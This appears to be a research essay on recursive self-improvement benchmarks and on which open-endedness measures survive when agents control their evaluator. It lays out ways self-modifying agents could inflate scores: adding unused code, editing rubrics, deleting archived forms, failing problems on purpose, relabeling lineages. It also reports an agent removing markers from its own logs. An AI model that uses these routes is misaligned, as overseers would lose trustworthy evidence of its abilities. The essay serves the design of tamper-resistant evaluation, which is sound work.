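On one task the baseline solves 11% of the problems, so an agent that reaches 74% has closed 71% (63/89) of the gap to a perfect score. Results below the baseline get negative scores, and invalid submissions score zero. Each of 13 frontier models made three attempts at every task. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average at 29.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 at 27.4%. On pre-training tasks, which concern the first and largest stage of training a language model, no model averaged more than 6.2%.

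RSI Bench measures skill at AI research. An agent may find a better training method, but nobody uses that method to build the agent that makes the next attempt, so even a perfect score would not demonstrate recursive self-improvement.

Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement "isn't here yet". They hypothesize that it requires at least proficiency at tasks like these, and they judge that current agents lack it. If both claims are right, their conclusion follows without the need for a closed loop, but both are open to question.

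The average of 29.7% is hard to interpret as a lack of proficiency, for several reasons:

- The best possible result may be unreachable. Suppose a task measures prediction error, the baseline is 3.0, and no method could get below 2.0 because language is never fully predictable. An agent that reaches 2.8 has closed 20% of the achievable gap, but only 7% of the gap to zero.
- Scale admits a task only if it is still hard for frontier models. A low average is partly a result of that rule.
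- The score averages three attempts, whereas a self-improving system would keep the best one and discard the others.

A human score under the same limits would help show what counts as proficient. Vals AI's *Vals RSI Index*, a similar benchmark, includes human references for this reason. The low scores are still informative, especially since Yi and Gosai also observed agents stopping early, testing unpromising ideas and looking for shortcuts, which would also hold back a self-improvement loop.

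Whether recursive self-improvement requires proficiency in all these areas depends on how the term is defined. A system that rewrites only its harness doesn't need to be good at pre-training. MetaRSI and *Hyperagents* both produced improvement procedures that beat their predecessors in swap tests, so in this limited sense, recursive self-improvement has already happened. Yi and Gosai use the term for AI systems that improve the whole process of building language models. Vals AI's definition is stricter and requires AI to develop its successors without human involvement. Under these two definitions, poor results on pre-training are relevant evidence and Scale's conclusion is plausible, but it is too broad if it also covers loops that edit a harness.

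Other benchmarks come closer to testing a self-improvement loop. *SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lets systems improve themselves, then grades the gains on five levels by how far they carry over beyond the training conditions. This tests whether an improvement generalises, but a system that never changes its editing procedure could still do well.

RSI Bench could be part of a direct test. GPT-6 Astra scored 24.9% and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra 29.7%, so the newer model is better at this kind of research. But these scores don't show how much of the improvement came from the older model's work and how much from OpenAI's researchers. Developers could separate the two by letting the older model design a successor's training without human help, then giving both models the same research tasks and budget. If the successor did better, the improvement could be credited to the older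 model. This would be a swap test for whole models, though it would cost far more than the ignition test.

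## Which open-endedness measures hold up when agents control the evaluator

Swap tests and research benchmarks depend on scores that the agents can't change. The measures from artificial life track persistence, novelty or complexity instead of success, but researchers still calculate each one from an input, such as a list of components, a fitness test or a record of past versions. An agent that can edit that input can raise the measure without becoming more capable.

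### Four levels of control

How easily an agent can do this depends on what it can access. Each level in the table adds to the powers in the rows above it.

| Level | What the agent can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Self-editing | Change its own prompts, tools and code | ELITE, which accepts edits without task scores |
| Score access | Also read its scores | *Hyperagents*, whose meta agent reads earlier results |
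| Judge editing | Also change the rubrics or judges that score it | The Red Queen Gödel Machine, whose judges still have to pass an anchor |
| Record editing | Also change the logs or the archive | The Darwin Gödel Machine, when an agent removed markers from its own logs |

The levels describe what an agent can do in practice, whatever its developers intended, and real systems don't always fit a single level. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agent could change its logs but not the detector that read them. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues kept the evaluation fixed, but the agents wrote their own performance tracker. A run history taken from that tracker instead of the official evaluation would be based on a record the agents can edit.

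Several studies from 2026 apply measures of novelty, persistence or complexity to language-model systems, but none let the agents edit the measure. We can therefore only infer the effects of judge editing and record editing from how researchers calculate each measure.

### Evolutionary activity: tools in place of genes

Evolutionary activity statistics count components over time. In a self-modifying agent, the components could be tools, prompt rules or functions in the code, and each generation could be a time step. This count fails at the lowest level of control, because an agent controls what its own code contains.

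A hypothetical agent keeps three functions for ten generations: one searches files, one edits them and one runs tests. In generation 3 it adds backup copies of five old functions but never calls them. The test runner has no effect until generation 6, when the agent starts to act on its output.

| Function | Generations present | Generations in which removing it lowers the score |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 10 | 10 |
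| Edit | 10 | 10 |
| Run tests | 10 | 5 |
| Five unused copies | 8 each | 0 |
| **Total activity** | **70** | **25** |

The unused copies contribute 40 of the 70 points. They also look like innovations. If new activity covers components with a count between 4 and 9, it equals (5 × 8) / 8 = 5, all from the unused copies.

The last column counts causal use instead of presence. In each generation, researchers disable each function, rerun a fixed set of tasks that the agent can't alter, and add a point only if success falls by more than the noise. Total activity drops to 25 and new activity to 5 / 3 = 1.67. The new activity now comes from the test runner, the only function that became useful during the run.

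Persistence is weaker evidence of usefulness in self-modifying agents than in artificial life because agents copy code deliberately and exactly. In artificial life, random mutation keeps damaging every part of a genome, so a part that stays intact for a long time probably does so because selection removed the damaged copies. A coding agent leaves a file unchanged unless it chooses to edit it, so a useless function can stay intact without selection. An agent that could see its activity score might even adopt a rule against deleting anything to raise it.

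A neutral shadow would remove some of this false activity, since code that the agent always copies would persist under random choice too. But a new version inherits its parent's code as a block, so if one good edit makes a version the ancestor of most later ones, its useless functions spread too. The same version may well die out in the shadow, and subtracting the shadow's activity would then make those functions look adaptive.

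Real systems keep parts they don't use. LEGO-Prover, a theorem-proving system, stores lemmas so later proofs can build on them. *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024) examined the system's released logs and found that proofs very rarely reused a lemma and never reused the same one twice. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025) found no evidence of direct reuse and suggested the lemmas were too specific to help with other problems. Every stored lemma would still gain activity in each round.

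Counting how often an agent uses a component is better than only checking that the component is present, but it isn't enough. *Where is Physical RSI capability from?* (2026) follows families of tools across rounds and counts direct use, modification and derivation as reuse. Because modification counts as reuse, an agent could raise the total by rewriting a worthless tool every round.

*LAGO* (2026) comes closer to a causal test. Its agent stores reusable procedures in a library, and the complete system solved 30 of 50 SWE-bench Pro tasks. It solved 24 with the library disabled and 28 with the contents of the reused procedures shuffled. Taken at face value, only two of the six tasks lost without the library depended on the procedures having the right content. However, the scores of 24 and 28 each have a margin of error of about seven tasks, so the experiment is more useful as an example of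 the method than as a measurement of the effect.

Shuffling also helps when an agent cheats by adding a check that stops it from starting unless every function is present. Removing any unused copy would then lower the score, so all the copies would seem necessary. If researchers keep the function in place but scramble what it does, the agent still passes a simple presence check, and scrambling an unused copy doesn't lower the score. A check that compares the exact code would defeat shuffling too, so researchers could also add the function to a clean agent outside the loop and see whether that agent improves. This proposal is untested, and it would miss functions that only work in combination.

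### What changes when a language model makes the mutations

A shadow for these systems also needs the right source of mutations. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, had language models repeatedly rewrite small programs that control an agent on a grid. They kept every valid rewrite, so there was no selection. In their main experiment, they ran 150 chains of 300 rewrites with 50 different prompts. They counted distinct programs and distinct structures, where programs share a structure if they differ only in details such as whether the agent turns left or right.

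87% of the chains produced fewer than 20 structures each, while a conventional mutation operator, which replaces random parts of a program, produced about 143 per chain. A useless structure can therefore keep recurring because the model tends to generate it. A shadow with random mutations would quickly lose such structures, making the real run look more adaptive than it is.

The prompt mattered even more for novelty. Chains averaged 140 structures when Gurkan and colleagues asked for "exploratory modifications", but only 1.7 when they asked for "a small mutation". An agent that can edit its own instructions could produce far more new forms by changing one line, with no selection and no gain in ability. The experiment used a tiny programming language and mostly one small model, so the effect may differ in size for a full agent. Even so, the shadow should use the same model and editing prompt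 as the real run at every stage. Channon's method of regularly copying the real population into the shadow would keep the prompts matched, as long as the prompt is copied too.

It is also hard to say when two pieces of code are the same component. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) analysed 121 runs of four systems that evolve programs but don't edit themselves. In a typical run, about 30% of added lines were exact copies of lines that the same lineage had deleted, usually about five iterations earlier. If the counter resumes whenever a line returns, this cycling adds activity without adding anything new.

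Matching components by exact text can also be too strict. Pelleriti and colleagues went back to 36 points where a run had found its best program so far and gave a model the original prompt ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but the typical new program recovered 76% of the original score. A count of identical lines would miss that the approach had persisted. López-Díaz and colleagues point out that a component can also keep its identity while it acquires a new function or becomes obsolete. Researchers have to choose a rule for matching components, and the agent must not be able to change the rule or get around it, for example by renaming a tool to make it look new.

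### MODES: the fitness test has to stay outside

All four MODES measures need a family tree and a fitness test, and novelty also needs a record of earlier forms.

When an agent can edit only itself, an outside fitness test keeps the complexity measure informative, except that the agent can still inflate it by making every part necessary. That protection is lost if the agent can also edit the judge. For example, an agent has six tools, and disabling either of two of them lowers its success on outside tests, so its complexity is 2. The agent then adds a rule to the rubric that awards a point for each different tool it uses. Disabling any of the six now lowers its score, so its complexity rises to 6 although the tools haven't changed.

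Even when an agent doesn't edit its judge, the tests that guide its search can be misleading about which parts of a program matter. Pelleriti and colleagues used private tests to rescore the successive best programs from 30 pairings of a run and a contest problem. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610 even though its public score rose. Some parts of ShinkaEvolve's program would count as meaningful on the public tests but may have lowered its score on the private ones. Removal tests should therefore use tasks kept out of the search.

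A novelty measure can also count a program as a new form when only a number in it has changed. Adjusting numerical settings was the most common kind of edit in these runs. On mathematical tasks, a short automatic search over the settings of one mid-run program matched or beat the run's final result in 13 of 15 cases. Much of the gain from the later programs therefore needed no new idea, even though the programs were new. Ignoring such settings, much as Gurkan and colleagues ignore details to compare structures, would give a lower and more meaningful count. For one of their prompts, the average chain contained 52 distinct programs but only 6 structures.

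An agent that can edit the record could delete old forms from the history so that they count as novel when they return. The amount of recycled code in the study by Pelleriti and colleagues suggests that many forms could be reused this way. A separate machine could keep a safe record without storing every program by using a Bloom filter, which Dolson and colleagues suggest as a way to save memory. The filter is a compact store of fingerprints that sometimes identifies a new form as old but never an old form as new, so its errors would only lower the novelty score.

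The family tree needs the same protection. If an agent can relabel a new version as the descendant of an old one, a dead lineage will seem to have survived and will pass the persistence filter.

### Observers and problems that agents choose

If novelty means surprising an observer, an agent that can choose or train the observer can keep it surprised. For example, if the agent wipes the observer's memory every week, the observer will find the same ten lessons new and learn from them each time. Hughes and colleagues rule out some of this manipulation by requiring the observer's loss to be fixed in advance, but the observer's memory also needs protection from the agent.

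The count of new problems that are later solved fails in a similar way if the agent sets both the problem and the pass mark. It can write a slightly different puzzle each day and accept any answer. Score access alone may let the agent fail a problem on purpose so that it looks hard, then solve it. With record editing, the agent could delete its most able ancestors from the record so that problems they had solved would seem new.

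Agents could still propose the problems if someone else controlled the pass mark and tested stored earlier versions of the agents on each problem. The count would then show that current agents can solve problems that earlier agents couldn't. This is closer to evidence of improvement than the other measures because it uses an outside standard, though the problems might still be trivial.

A frozen observer outside the system avoids manipulation of this kind, at least until it saturates. *TerraLingua* (2026), for example, uses an outside observer to study language-model agents. Its agents live on a grid, where they search for food, reproduce, die and leave text notes that others can read and rewrite. The notes may contain anything from a food location to a set of rules for sharing energy. A separate model reads the records of the run, rates how new each note is and infers which earlier notes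 influenced it. The agents never see these ratings or inferences, so they can't optimise for them.

The table compares three of the conditions, each with five runs. In "unreadable notes", agents could write notes but couldn't see any existing ones.

| Condition | Highly novel notes | Average complexity of notes | Average length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: scarce food | 0.21% | 0.68 | 1,671 steps |
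| Abundant food and longer memory | 1.06% | 0.63 | 419 steps |
| Unreadable notes | 0.12% | 0.60 | 2,251 steps |

Runs with abundant food had five times the share of highly novel notes that standard runs had, but shorter chains of influence. Their longest chain averaged 102 notes, compared with 175 in the standard runs. *TerraLingua* concludes that the extra novelty was mostly noise and that novelty alone can't establish open-endedness. The general point is sound, but the comparison is weaker than it looks because the standard runs lasted four times as long. That gave them more time to build long chains. They also accumulated more old notes for each new one to resemble, which would lower their novelty scores.

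The unreadable-notes condition is a better control because it prevents one note from influencing another. Chains of influence stayed short in this condition even though its runs lasted longest, which is good evidence that the chains in the other conditions reflected some real reuse.

Agents in *TerraLingua* cannot alter the observer, but they produce everything it reads. An agent that knew about the observer could add a false link to the chain by writing "inspired by the old food map" in a note that did not draw on the map. It could also raise its complexity score by writing more elaborately, because the score combines features such as unusual vocabulary and sentence structure. In another condition, where the prompt encouraged creativity, agents' notes had the highest average complexity, 0.73, but their populations died out after about 108 steps because they neglected finding food and reproducing.

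### What each measure can still show

The table sets out what must stay outside the agent's control for each measure to remain informative.

| Measure | Required fixed input | What it can still show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity, counted by presence | Component definitions and the record of each version's contents | How long the agent keeps its parts | That the parts are useful |
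| Activity, counted by causal use | The tasks, the scorer and the removal procedure | Which parts the agent depends on, and for how long | That the whole agent has improved |
| MODES change and novelty | The family tree, the fitness test and the record of earlier forms | Whether the agent produces new forms or returns to old ones | That the new forms are better |
| MODES complexity | The family tree, the fitness test and the removal procedure | How many parts affect performance on that test | That more parts mean more ability |
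| MODES ecology | The family tree, the fitness test and the count of each type | Whether several types persist side by side | That the variety is useful |
| Surprise to an observer | The observer, its memory and its loss | That the output keeps surprising this observer | That the output is useful, or that novelty is endless if the observer is frozen |
| New problems solved | The pass mark and the earlier agents | That agents now solve problems that earlier ones couldn't | That the problems are worth solving |

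Most of these measures can support a claim that the system keeps changing. Anyone with a complete copy of the versions can compare their code and behaviour to see whether version 50 differs from the first 49, without deciding what counts as good. Showing that version 50 is better requires judging all the versions by the same standard.

An agent's control over the standard can remove the evidence that a rising score would otherwise provide. Suppose a score rises in 90% of runs in which the agent really improves and in 30% of runs in which it doesn't. A rise then triples the odds that the agent improved. If the agent can write the score and always makes it rise, both figures become 100%, and a rise doesn't change the odds. If an agent with this power never used it, its scores would still be informative, but outsiders would need other evidence to know that.

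A claim of improvement needs at least one standard that the agent can't alter. This could be a set of hidden tasks, an anchor with trusted labels, a measurement from the outside world or a panel of people. The agent can evolve any number of other judges as long as this standard remains in place.

### Does a fixed standard limit open-endedness?

A standard that agents can't change may also limit what they can become. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that fixing the evaluation and the choice of parents in *Hyperagents* "limits full self-modifiability", and they consider letting agents change both a promising direction. *TerraLingua* argues that metrics with preset dimensions conflict with open-endedness, because an open-ended system may develop in directions nobody thought to measure. This objection is serious because a coding agent that learned to prove theorems might show no progress on a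 coding test. If that test determined which versions survive, the system might discard the version that had learned to prove theorems.

But the discovery is lost only if the standard controls selection. Researchers can leave selection open and use a fixed standard just to measure the result, as *TerraLingua* does. It developed its scheme for classifying behaviour on early runs, then kept it unchanged for all later ones. The scheme may have missed important behaviour, but it didn't prevent the agents from producing it.

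A fixed standard can guide agents' work and still leave them considerable freedom. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) gave agents a short statement of values and had them improve a program over 15 sessions. The system restored the statement before every session and kept the final scorer and its data outside the agents' workspace. Agents with different values chose different algorithms, even though all agents on a task worked towards the same metric. Across six tasks, agents that valued openness to change scored higher than agents with no stated values, and those that valued conservation scored lower.

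When Liang and colleagues let agents revise their own values, the best-performing values did worse and the worst-performing did better, so the differences in performance narrowed. These values guided the agents' choices but didn't score their work, so the result is only indirect evidence about evaluators. Still, it suggests that controlling their own standards doesn't always help agents. The researchers could detect the effect because the outside scorer stayed the same.

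The goal can also change while the measure stays fixed. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) had a language model set a new target for a simulation in each round and used CLIP as a fixed measure of visual novelty. With one way of choosing targets, novelty rose by only 0.009 (± 0.004) from the first round to the last. This shows that the arrangement can work, but such a small gain is hardly evidence of open-endedness.

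Biological evolution has produced new forms without any fixed standard of quality. The fossil record supports the claim that life kept changing, whether or not a mammal is better than a trilobite. Similarly, developers who claim only that their system is open-ended need a trustworthy record of past versions but not a fixed standard. If they also claim that the system is improving, they need both.

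That standard has to stay the same only during a comparison. When the coding agent starts proving theorems, people can add a set of theorem-proving tasks and run both the old and new versions of the agent on it. They should also keep the coding tasks, to see whether the agent got worse at coding as it learned to prove theorems. This works only if someone outside the loop has kept the old versions runnable, including access to the models they used.
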